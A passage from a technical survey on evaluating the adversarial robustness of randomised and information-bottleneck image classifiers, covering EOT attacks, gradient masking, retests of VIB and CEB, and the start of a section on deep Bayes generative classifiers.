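The code omits the division by K because dividing would not change any sign. For PGD, the attacker replaces the first assignment with one that picks a random point in the box.

The attack needs N × K gradients, K times as many as before. A hundred steps with 20 draws each take 2,000 backward passes per image. Noise falls only with the square root of K, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The K passes within a step are independent, so a graphics processor with enough memory can run them in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence. In their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues argue that this extra computation doesn't protect a model, because making an attack take ten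 seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust.

### Averaging the loss or averaging the probability

Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives the true class on draw k. The attacker can try to raise either the average loss, (1/K) Σ −log pₖ, or the loss of the average probability, −log((1/K) Σ pₖ). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* writes EOT in terms of the average output probability, whereas *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* averages log-probabilities. If two draws give p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the average loss is 1.20 and the loss of the average probability is 0.69.

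The two objectives can also lead to opposite steps. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the first probability, 0.9, at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the second, 0.1, at a rate of 0.05. The average probability then rises at a rate of 0.125, so an attacker who wants to lower it darkens the pixel. The two losses change at rates of −0.3/0.9 = −0.33 and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, for an average of 0.08, so an attacker who wants to raise the average loss brightens the pixel. The steps differ because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to draws on which the true class already has a low probability.

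Some models average their probabilities over many codes, as Alemi and colleagues did with 12. Such a model takes its label from the average probability, so that average is the natural target for an attacker. If a model classifies a single code instead, the attacker wants as many draws as possible to be misclassified, and neither objective directly measures the fraction that are.

A signed step makes the average probability easy to attack. The gradient of the log of the average probability is the gradient of the average divided by the average. This divisor is positive and the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change any signs. The attacker can therefore average the K probability gradients and step against the sign of the result.

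### The mean code and the fixed seed

Averaging is expensive, so testers sometimes use cheaper substitutes. One is to set ξ to zero and always use the mean code μ(x). Each step then needs only one backward pass and has no noise. But this is the gradient of the loss at the average code, while the attacker needs the gradient of the average loss. For one coordinate with a small spread,

E[loss(μ + σξ)] ≈ loss(μ) + ½σ² × loss″(μ),

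where loss″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the code. The mean-code attack ignores the second term. It works well if σ is small or if the loss is nearly linear over the range of likely codes.

In the one-pixel example, the mean code gives a gradient with the wrong sign. Its gradient is 2 × (−0.05) × 2 = −0.2, while the average gradient is +0.12. The attacker therefore darkens the pixel at every step, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Adding steps or restarts doesn't help, because the attack follows the gradient of the wrong function.

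Croce and Hein used a similar shortcut successfully on JEM, a family of classifiers by Grathwohl and colleagues. They judged that the random component had little influence, so they attacked JEM-0 without averaging and reused the resulting images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the three versions was 6.36%, 8.15% and 9.92%. Grathwohl and colleagues had reported 19.8%, 41.8% and 47.6%. The slight rise in accuracy from JEM-0 to JEM-10 may be partly because the images, made against JEM-0, matched the other two versions less well.

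Fixing the random seed is the other common substitute. The attacker draws ξ once and uses the same value at every step, so the gradient is again noiseless. The attack then optimises the image for that draw. If the tester measures accuracy with the same seed, the model looks weaker than it is against an attacker who cannot predict its draws. With fresh draws, the attack may fail on many of them, making the model look stronger than it is.

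Xie and colleagues made the second error when they tested their own defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image before classifying it. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns and left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and reduced this to 0.0%. As a compromise for 3D objects, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* averages over batches of 40 views and reuses up to 80% of them from one step to the next, which saves work without fixing the whole set.

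In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied purifiers that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to undo noise. Two of the purifiers kept 60.25% and 54.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with one random draw per step, and 47.27% and 42.19% with ten. Both lost most of their robustness when the researchers gave the attacker every random number in advance.

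The last result applies only when the attacker knows the random draws, which a strict white-box attacker cannot see. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker could work them out from the seed or the state of the random number generator. The result also shows how much these purifiers depend on keeping the draws secret. Either substitute can still produce valid adversarial images, so the safest practice is to test those images on the real model with fresh draws and also run EOT.

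### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT and related methods to the defenses in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, including one that proposed a way to detect adversarial examples. Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking, which means that gradients fail to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget.

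*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence, and describes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values. Stochastic gradients vary with random draws at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as repeated passes through a generative model.

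| Defence | Images and budget | Type of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (l2) | Shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
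| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (l2) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | None found | 15% |

The l2 budgets are root-mean-square figures. Some of the original papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table shows each defence by itself.

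Dhillon and colleagues had proposed stochastic activation pruning, which sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random and scales up the rest. They tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 random draws per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode. The EOT identity does not hold exactly here, because the chance of dropping a value depends on its size and therefore on the image. The averaged attack still reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

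The random resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which makes 12,528 patterns. An attacker can get a usable average gradient from a modest sample of these patterns at each step, although Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many patterns as "computationally impossible" in their paper.

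The other randomised defence was a set of input transformations by Guo and colleagues. Some of these are also non-differentiable, including one that rebuilds the image from patches of clean pictures. To attack the non-differentiable ones, Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally on the forward pass and replaces the non-differentiable operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. A Gaussian VAE needs no such approximation, so EOT is enough to handle its sampling.

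Accuracy figures for random models also depend on how the tester counts a successful attack. Suppose the model misclassifies an attacked image on 30% of draws. In ten draws, it has a 97% chance of misclassifying the image at least once but only a 0.0006% chance of doing so all ten times. Athalye and colleagues therefore repeated their count under the strictest rule, in which an attack succeeds only if the model is wrong all ten times. Accuracy was still 0.0% for random resizing and below 10% for activation pruning at ε = 0.031.

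### Breaking the same defences with one draw

The 2018 results show that EOT can break these defences, but not that averaging was necessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attacks with a single draw per step. For every defence except Dhillon and colleagues', they also changed the number of steps, the step size or both. Besides the three defences from 2018, they included one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues, both of which researchers had since broken with EOT.

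| Defence | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | One draw: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attack on random resizing worked as well with 200 gradients as with 30,000. Gao and colleagues explain that an iterated attack already averages over its steps, as in the Gaussian pixel example above. They also compared attacks that each used 50 gradients on a classifier that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction. At an epsilon of 8/255, ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded on every image in the untargeted test and on 99.0% in the targeted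 test.

This changes the explanation for the failures of 2018. Dhillon and colleagues' tests were misleading mainly because they used one step, and Xie and colleagues' because they reused a few patterns. Ordinary PGD with enough steps would have shown that both defences were weak. Gao and colleagues found that EOT helps when a defence is sufficiently random, and they do not advise testers to drop it. A tester seldom knows in advance whether a defence is random enough for EOT to help.

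### Five signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues also listed five kinds of behaviour that suggest masking:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated attacks, which suggests that the iterated attack gets stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
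4. Random search, with 100,000 or more points inside the budget, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. In its designers' own tests, the defence combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on images made with a different, adversarially trained network. Lower accuracy under the black-box attack is a sign of masked gradients. BPDA later reduced the defence's accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% that ordinary PGD training kept in the same study.

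An attack can fail without showing any of the five signs of failure. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, and it is especially likely to miss failures caused by noisy gradients. If single-draw gradients are partly right, ten steps still cause more misclassifications than one, and a large budget causes more than a small one, so the attack looks normal even though it is weaker than it should be.

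### A defence that passes all five checks

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that treated the five signs as a sufficient test. As a counterexample, they chose the defence in one of these papers, parametric noise injection by Rakin and colleagues. It adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, learns the strength of the noise, and trains the network on adversarial images. Rakin and colleagues had reported that it shows none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report without repeating the checks.

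They trained ResNet-50 networks with and without noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten-step PGD and five restarts. The results at ε = 4/255 were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Noise in weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in weights, one strength per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
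| Noise in weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise in outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Noise in outputs, one strength per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

Every noisy network looked more robust than the plain one when the attack used one draw per step, but was less robust when it used 25. The noisy networks were also more accurate on clean images, so the noise may have weakened the attacks used in training and made the networks less robust. A test on DeiT-S, a transformer, gave the same result with all 1,000 classes and only five draws per step. At 4/255, noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 27.24% to between 29.99% and 31.07%, but accuracy under EOT was about 26%.

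The evidence is less consistent for one-step attacks. Under FGSM with averaging, all the noisy DeiT-S networks were slightly more accurate than the plain one, and so was one of the noisy ResNet-50 networks compared with the plain ResNet-50. The case against noise injection therefore depends on results from the iterated attack.

The EOT attack also used 25 times as many gradients as the ordinary one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of extra computation. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) found that increasing PGD steps from 10 to 100 cut the accuracy of a noise-injection network on CIFAR-10 from 49.4% to 31.4%. A long attack with one draw per step might have removed some of the apparent gain in the ImageNet tests too. The counterexample holds either way, because the defence passed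 the checklist and then lost its whole advantage to a stronger attack within the same epsilon budget.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist, and concede that even this may miss some forms of masking.

### AutoAttack for random models

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack, their standard ensemble of four attacks, to classifiers with a random component. In the adapted version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients before each step and runs once with cross-entropy and once with the untargeted DLR loss. Square Attack keeps a random change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model. To save time, they reduced its limit from 5,000 steps to 1,000.

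They left out FAB because it looks for the smallest successful change and so returns images at or very near the class boundary, where a slight variation in the model is enough to restore the correct label. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, measured a closely related effect by adding random noise of up to 8/255 to images that already fooled a network. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the noise raised accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37% on FAB images and from 0.39% to 56.41% on Square Attack images, but accuracy on PGD images stayed at 0.00%. Wu and colleagues explain that Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so its images also tend to lie close to the boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss and moves well past it.

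Croce and Hein tested nine combinations of random model and budget, including the JEM models. They averaged accuracy over five runs and, for each image, used whichever attack did better on average. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven and by more than 25 in three. For one adversarially trained defence by Yang and colleagues, accuracy at 8/255 fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR on most models. Square Attack added little where they ran it. On one network it left accuracy at 78.61%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 48.81%.

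Croce and Hein's (2020) public *AutoAttack* code includes a version called "rand", which runs only the two forms of Auto-PGD, without restarts, and averages the gradient over 20 draws per step. The standard version does no averaging, so the tester has to select "rand". In Torchattacks, another public library, Auto-PGD uses one draw per step unless the tester asks for more.

Twenty draws is a default, and some models may need more. One way to check is to increase the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling, as *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) did before settling on 20 for its purifier. Even then, the leveling off does not prove that the attack is strong. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD plus EOT generally succeeded more often than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers at 8/255.

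Even an exact average gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current image, so the next step may still fail to increase the loss if the averaged loss is rough. Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore average over nearby images as well as over random draws. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of their attack reduced the noise-injection network's accuracy to 13.7%, while 100 steps of PGD reduced it to 31.4%. The same smoothing lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all, which has a rough loss but no randomness, from 48.2% to 30.7%.

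Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner report in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the usual EOT attack cut the accuracy of their random-transformation defence by 19%, while a stronger attack cut it by 83%.

Averaging can also cancel useful gradients. Suppose a model picks one of two networks at random, and their gradients at a pixel are equal and opposite. The average is zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixel, although changing it in either direction would raise one network's loss and might fool the model half the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* studies models that choose among networks at random. It shows that PGD adapted to the randomness can overstate their robustness, and that they are more vulnerable than standard adversarially trained networks under an attack designed for them.

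## Classifiers that read a sampled code: the claim of 2016 and the retest of 2021

In 2016 Alemi and colleagues proposed the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which trains a classifier to sample a latent code and predict the label from it. They reported that VIB made networks significantly more robust to adversarial examples. Their argument rested mainly on what the code leaves out of the image, rather than on noise in the attacker's gradient. A 2021 retest that Alemi co-wrote found that most of the reported robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

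### A price on information

The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. A code that identifies one of ten equally common digits must carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, about the label. The information bottleneck, an idea from 1999, looks for a code Z that reveals much about the label Y and little about the image X:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X).

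Nobody can compute either term exactly for a deep network, so Alemi and colleagues replaced each with a bound. In the notation used earlier for the VAE, their training loss is

E[−log p(y | z)] + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is the cross-entropy of the classifier that reads the code. It is at least as large as the uncertainty about the label that remains once the code is known, so lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Z; Y). The divergence, averaged over images, is at least I(Z; X), so lowering it limits how much information the code can contain about the image.

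If one coordinate of the code records a stray mark that has no bearing on which digit the image shows, it increases the divergence term without reducing the cross-entropy. Training therefore pushes that coordinate towards μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, where its divergence is zero and it carries no information. An attacker who changes only the stray mark then has no effect on the label.

The noise also hides small shifts in the coordinates that remain in use. If an attack moves the mean of a coordinate by 0.1 while its spread is 1, the old and new distributions almost coincide. An observer guessing from one code which distribution it came from would be right only 52% of the time.

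Both arguments assume that a small change to the image causes a small change to the code, but the loss does not require this. The loss is computed on training images, not on altered versions of them, so an attacker may find a faint pattern that moves the mean by 10 instead of 0.1. Korshunova and colleagues later argued similarly that bottleneck losses do not penalise mistakes on perturbed images, so the network can place its class boundaries anywhere.

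### The evidence of 2016

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues compared VIB with an ordinary network and one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They averaged each VIB prediction over 12 codes, partly to give the attacker a consistent gradient. All the models correctly classified more than 98.4% of the unaltered digits.

They ran FGSM on the first 1,000 test digits. At ε = 0.35, the ordinary network's accuracy was about 5% and the dropout network's was about 16%. At ε = 0.5, these fell to about 1% and 5%. VIB did better than both, and its lead grew with β. They plotted this lead as a ratio, which can make a small gain look large. Ten times an accuracy of 1% is only 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits.

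Alemi and colleagues also used Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It reduced both comparison networks to 0% accuracy but often failed against VIB within its iteration limit. They counted these failures as robustness. The attack had no epsilon budget, however, and two years later Athalye and colleagues listed the failure of such attacks among the signs of gradient masking.

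VIB models also resisted the l2 attack surprisingly well even when β was close to zero and the loss barely penalized information, which is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck argument. Alemi and colleagues suggested that their combination of a Gaussian code and a softmax classifier behaves approximately like a quadratic function, which can be more robust than a linear one. If so, much of the apparent robustness came from the architecture rather than from compression.

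For ImageNet they did not train a whole network. They took 1,536 features per image from a trained Inception ResNet V2 and put a small VIB network with a code of 1,024 coordinates on top. With β = 0.01 it reached 80.12% accuracy with codes that carried about 45 bits per image, while a deterministic network on the same features reached 78.75%. They then tried to make each model label 30 correctly classified images "soccer ball":

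| Model | Attacks that reached the target | Average l2 change | Average l-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network on the same features | 30 of 30 | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| Unmodified Inception ResNet V2 | 30 of 30 | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| VIB | 17 of 30 | 43.27 | 0.92 |

The 13 failed attacks did not reach the chosen class, but all 30 attacks on VIB changed the label, so VIB resisted none of them by the untargeted standard. The much larger changes to the images are better evidence for the claim, since viewers could see many of them. But an attack that follows a poor gradient also makes larger changes than it needs to.

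Alemi and colleagues described iterated gradient attacks in their survey of the field but tested only FGSM and the l2 attack, not iterated FGSM.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

VIB puts a price on everything the code reveals about the image, including the label itself. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) charges only for what the code reveals beyond the label. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained it with the loss

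E[−log p(y | z) + e^(−ρ) × log(q(z | x) / p(z | y))].

Here p(z | y) is a normal distribution with a learned centre for each class, whereas VIB uses a single prior for all classes. A lower ρ means stronger compression. Fischer and Alemi fixed every spread at 1, so the penalty averages to e^(−ρ) times half the squared distance between the image's mean code and the centre of its class. Training therefore draws the codes of all frog images towards one point.

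They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ρ. Those with ρ below 1 failed to learn. The rest had 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under 20-step PGD, every successful CEB model with ρ of 4 or less was also more accurate than that network at most values of ε, although none was trained on adversarial images. On ImageNet, deep CEB networks kept roughly 15% to 20% accuracy under a targeted attack at 16/255 that left ordinary networks below 1%.

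The result depended on a design choice unrelated to the bottleneck. Fischer and Alemi had removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. CEB models that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the l-infinity attack.

The attack on CIFAR-10 also covered a short distance. Each step was 4/3 × ε/20, so 20 steps could move a pixel by at most 1.33ε, less than the 2ε that an attack with a random start needs to reach every point in the box.

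*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) argues that such models do not mask their gradients. It reports that a CEB model withstood adversarial images made on a second CEB model and on the network of Mądry and colleagues even better than images made on itself. This result does not rule out masking. Masking in the target cannot directly weaken images made on another network, but such transfer attacks are often weak for other reasons. Images made on the network of Mądry and colleagues are fitted to that network's mistakes, and if CEB training masks gradients, images made on the second CEB model will be weak too.

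### The retest of 2021

Korshunova and colleagues rebuilt the MNIST experiment from the original VIB program, again averaging over S = 12 codes per prediction. They trained ten models for each value of β, since a single training run can give an unusually good result by chance. They tested the models in this sampled mode and in a mean mode, which uses only μ(x).

Under FGSM, VIB again looked far more robust than the deterministic baseline. But accuracy stayed above 10% at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any image solid grey, so FGSM was failing to find some adversarial images. The original experiment may not have had this problem, because Alemi and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1. If they measured ε on that scale, their 0.5 equals 0.25 on the 0–1 scale.

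Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD at ε = 0.2 on VIB models with β = 0.01, using 40 steps of 0.01. With more random restarts, accuracy fell to zero. At ε = 0.1, VIB was less robust than the deterministic baseline when the attack used enough restarts.

For CIFAR-10 they used a smaller residual network than Fischer and Alemi had, and trained it ten times per setting. They left out runs that had collapsed to chance, and the remaining models had more than 90% accuracy on clean images. Under 20-step PGD from a single start, CEB looked strong, but so did some of the deterministic networks. A few of these beat the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, although they had no bottleneck, adversarial training or other regularisation.

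The strongest test combined three attacks at 8/255:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio, 100 steps and five restarts.
- MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes using the margin between logits, with 200 steps and ten restarts.

Together these attacks use at least 3,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 in the single PGD run. They reduced the accuracy of every deterministic network to zero. The accuracy of the CEB models varied widely from one training run to another, and the best model, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8%. The adversarially trained 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack, so CEB's apparent advantage over adversarial training disappeared.

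Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks make a difference. Some CEB models were clearly better than the deterministic baseline even under the strongest attack, and nobody has explained why the outcome depends so much on the random start of training. Part of the 15.8% may also be due to the attack still failing to find some adversarial images.

The 2021 retest also tested the idea of discarding useless detail on an invented problem with two inputs. The first input lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so a classifier needs only one bit, the sign of this input, to get every label right. The second input lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. A classifier that used only the sign of the first input would keep 90% accuracy against an attacker who can move each input by 1. But even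 though the problem was designed to suit the bottleneck, the trained VIB classifier also relied on the second input, whose sign such an attacker can always flip.

### Sampling noise and a bad loss surface

An attack on a sampling classifier can fail because each draw gives a different gradient. It can also fail because the loss itself gives poor directions, either because it is flat around the image or because it changes so abruptly that the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. Both make a model look robust, but they call for different remedies:

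| Check | Sampling noise | Flat or jagged loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient twice at the same image | The results differ | The results agree |
| Average over more codes per step | The attack improves | Usually little changes |
| Use the mean code for both attack and prediction | The problem disappears | The problem remains |
| Add restarts or change the loss function | Each gradient is as noisy as before | The attack often improves |

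A one-pixel example shows why restarts help on a flat loss. Suppose the budget is 8 and the loss is constant until the pixel has risen by more than 6, then climbs steeply. The gradient at the original image is zero for every draw, so averaging a thousand draws still gives zero. A random start has a 2/16, or 12.5%, chance of landing on the slope, and at least one of 20 starts lands there 93% of the time. Something similar happened to VIB on MNIST, though with hundreds of pixels the chance for each start can be far smaller.

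The clearest evidence that sampling was not the main cause comes from CEB. Fischer and Alemi sampled codes only during training and used mean codes at test time, so the models they attacked were deterministic, and EOT would have returned the same gradient as a single pass. The models' high accuracy under PGD cannot have come from noise in the attacker's gradient. The deterministic networks in the 2021 retest support the same conclusion, since they too looked robust under 20-step PGD and then their accuracy fell to zero.

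Korshunova and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images for their best CEB model. Cross-entropy was flat over large parts of the permitted region, whereas in adversarially trained networks it usually slopes smoothly. This fits the results of the combined attack, two parts of which did not use cross-entropy. Training with noise may contribute to the flatness, though none of these experiments tested this. A network can keep its predictions correct under noise by moving the classes far apart in code space. With the noise switched off, the classifier would then be so confident that its loss would barely change.

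The evidence for VIB is less clear. Alemi and colleagues found that switching to the mean code had no noticeable effect on their results, which suggests that sampling noise contributed little. In the retest, however, sampled and mean codes gave different results on MNIST. On a second invented problem, with one reliable input and 100 weak ones, VIB looked more robust than a linear classifier only when its code was sampled. Sampling therefore seems to affect the measured robustness of some VIB models. The retest does not show how much of that effect would remain after averaging over many more than 12 codes.

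Restarts complicate the comparison because each restart on a sampling model brings new random draws as well as a new starting point. If the tester counts an attack as successful when any restart succeeds, some successes may be due to lucky draws, and those images would not fool the model on fresh codes.

### Beta-variational classifiers

*β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack* (Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto, 2020) tested a model that keeps the VAE's image decoder and adds a classifier. The decoder and classifier read the same sampled code of 100 coordinates, so training shapes the code both to rebuild the image and to predict the label. The divergence term becomes β × |KL − C|, which keeps the amount of information in the code near a chosen capacity C instead of always pushing it down.

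They attacked the classifier on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothes, with 40 PGD steps of 0.01. Changing C had no consistent effect on robustness. They also tried an l1 penalty on the classifier, in the hope that it would ignore most of the code. Four of the eight settings gave these accuracies:

| Images and penalty strength | No attack | ¼ of largest ε | ½ | ¾ | Largest ε |
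|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10⁻⁶ (largest ε = 0.3) | 93.95% | 13.60% | 9.88% | 9.18% | 4.71% |
| MNIST, 10⁻⁷ (largest ε = 0.3) | 84.52% | 4.98% | 2.18% | 2.15% | 2.54% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10⁻⁵ (largest ε = 0.1) | 72.2% | 26.0% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10⁻⁶ (largest ε = 0.1) | 76.4% | 21.6% | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Maggipinto and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over codes. Their published algorithm starts from the original image and takes one gradient per step. As printed, it adds the gradient itself rather than its sign. The attack was probably weaker than it could have been. The slight rise from 2.15% to 2.54% in the second row as ε grew also suggests a weak attack. This does not weaken their conclusion that the model is not robust, since a better attack could only lower the figures.

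They had more success using the decoder to detect attacks. For example, when the classifier labelled an attacked 0 as a 6, the decoder's reconstruction also looked like a 6, so it differed visibly from the input. A simple detector based on the reconstruction error separated clean from attacked MNIST digits with about 95% to 99% accuracy in the models with the l1 penalty, but with only 63% to 85% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The attack targeted only the classifier and was not designed to keep the reconstruction error low.

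### Bottlenecks after the retest

Later work has mostly added other techniques to the bottleneck. Qian, Chen and Huang (2021) state in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference* that VIB models cannot withstand strong attacks such as PGD. They train their own model to match the outputs of a second network on clean images, and add FGSM images to the training data.

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that adds a loss term meant to separate an image's content from its style. The paper cites the 2021 retest and its warning about misleading gradients, but its comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST uses only FGSM and 20-step PGD. Under PGD, plain VIB keeps 41.84% accuracy on MNIST and 3.98% on Fashion-MNIST, while the new method keeps 53.71% and 14.06%. The retest had shown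 that VIB's accuracy on MNIST can fall to zero when PGD has enough restarts, so the MNIST figures are weak evidence of either model's robustness.

Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, use a much stronger test. In their approach, a small "student" network learns from a larger, adversarially trained "teacher". The compression term of the bottleneck becomes a penalty on differences between the two networks' internal features, so the student has no random code to sample. They add a second teacher trained only on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

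| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, robust teacher only | 83.25% | 60.10% | 54.53% | 51.81% |
| Features from both teachers | 84.02% | 60.86% | 54.77% | 51.89% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack is less than three points lower than under PGD, so these figures do not show the collapse that CEB suffered. But the student trains on PGD images at 8/255, and the attacked images carry nine tenths of the weight in its label loss. Takahashi and colleagues themselves cite research that identifies adversarial training as the real source of robustness in such students and distillation as an efficient way to pass it on. The second teacher raises clean accuracy by 0.77 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images.

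## Classifiers built from generative models: the claim of 2018 and the attack of 2020

A bottleneck classifier limits the information in its code, but it does not check whether an image resembles the class it assigns. In 2018 Li and colleagues built classifiers that do, and reported that these classifiers resisted iterated attacks better than discriminative ones did. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the most robust version to below 5% using ordinary PGD with a simpler loss.

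### The argument for modelling images

A discriminative classifier divides the whole space of possible images into classes, including the vast regions that contain nothing but noise, and it may label noise with high confidence. A generative classifier instead learns a distribution p(x | y) over the images of each class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x).

To get a picture of a cat labelled "dog", an attacker must make it more probable under the model of dogs than under the model of cats. If the model of dogs is accurate, a picture of a cat with faint noise added is still very improbable under it.

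This argument relies on what Li and colleagues call the "off-manifold" conjecture, that the images of a class occupy a thin sheet in the space of all images and adversarial examples lie away from it. If so, a low value of p(x | y) should reveal an attack. Earlier defences had used a separate generative model as a purifier or detector, but its features could differ from the classifier's, so an image might pass the detector as natural and still fool the classifier. A generative classifier uses the same model to classify images and to detect attacks.

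Li and colleagues acknowledged evidence against their position. Gilmer and colleagues had challenged the conjecture with an artificial problem about classifying points on spheres, and spammers had long evaded filters that use naive Bayes, the best-known generative classifier. Li and colleagues did not claim that their models would resist every attack.

### How deep Bayes classifies an image

Naive Bayes treats the pixels of an image as independent once the class is known, which is a poor description of pictures. Deep Bayes replaces it with a VAE-style model of images, labels and latent codes. Li and colleagues compared several ways of linking the three. In the version named GBZ, which they found most robust, the code generates both the image and the label. GBZ classifies an image as follows:

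1. For each candidate label y, an encoder reads the image together with that label and outputs a mean and a spread.
2. A random number generator draws ten codes from the resulting normal distribution.
3. For each code z, one decoder rebuilds the image as x\* and another predicts label probabilities y\*.
4. Each code receives a score, −‖x − x\*‖² − cross-entropy(y\*, y) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y).
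5. The logit for y is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the ten codes.
6. A softmax over the logits gives the label probabilities.

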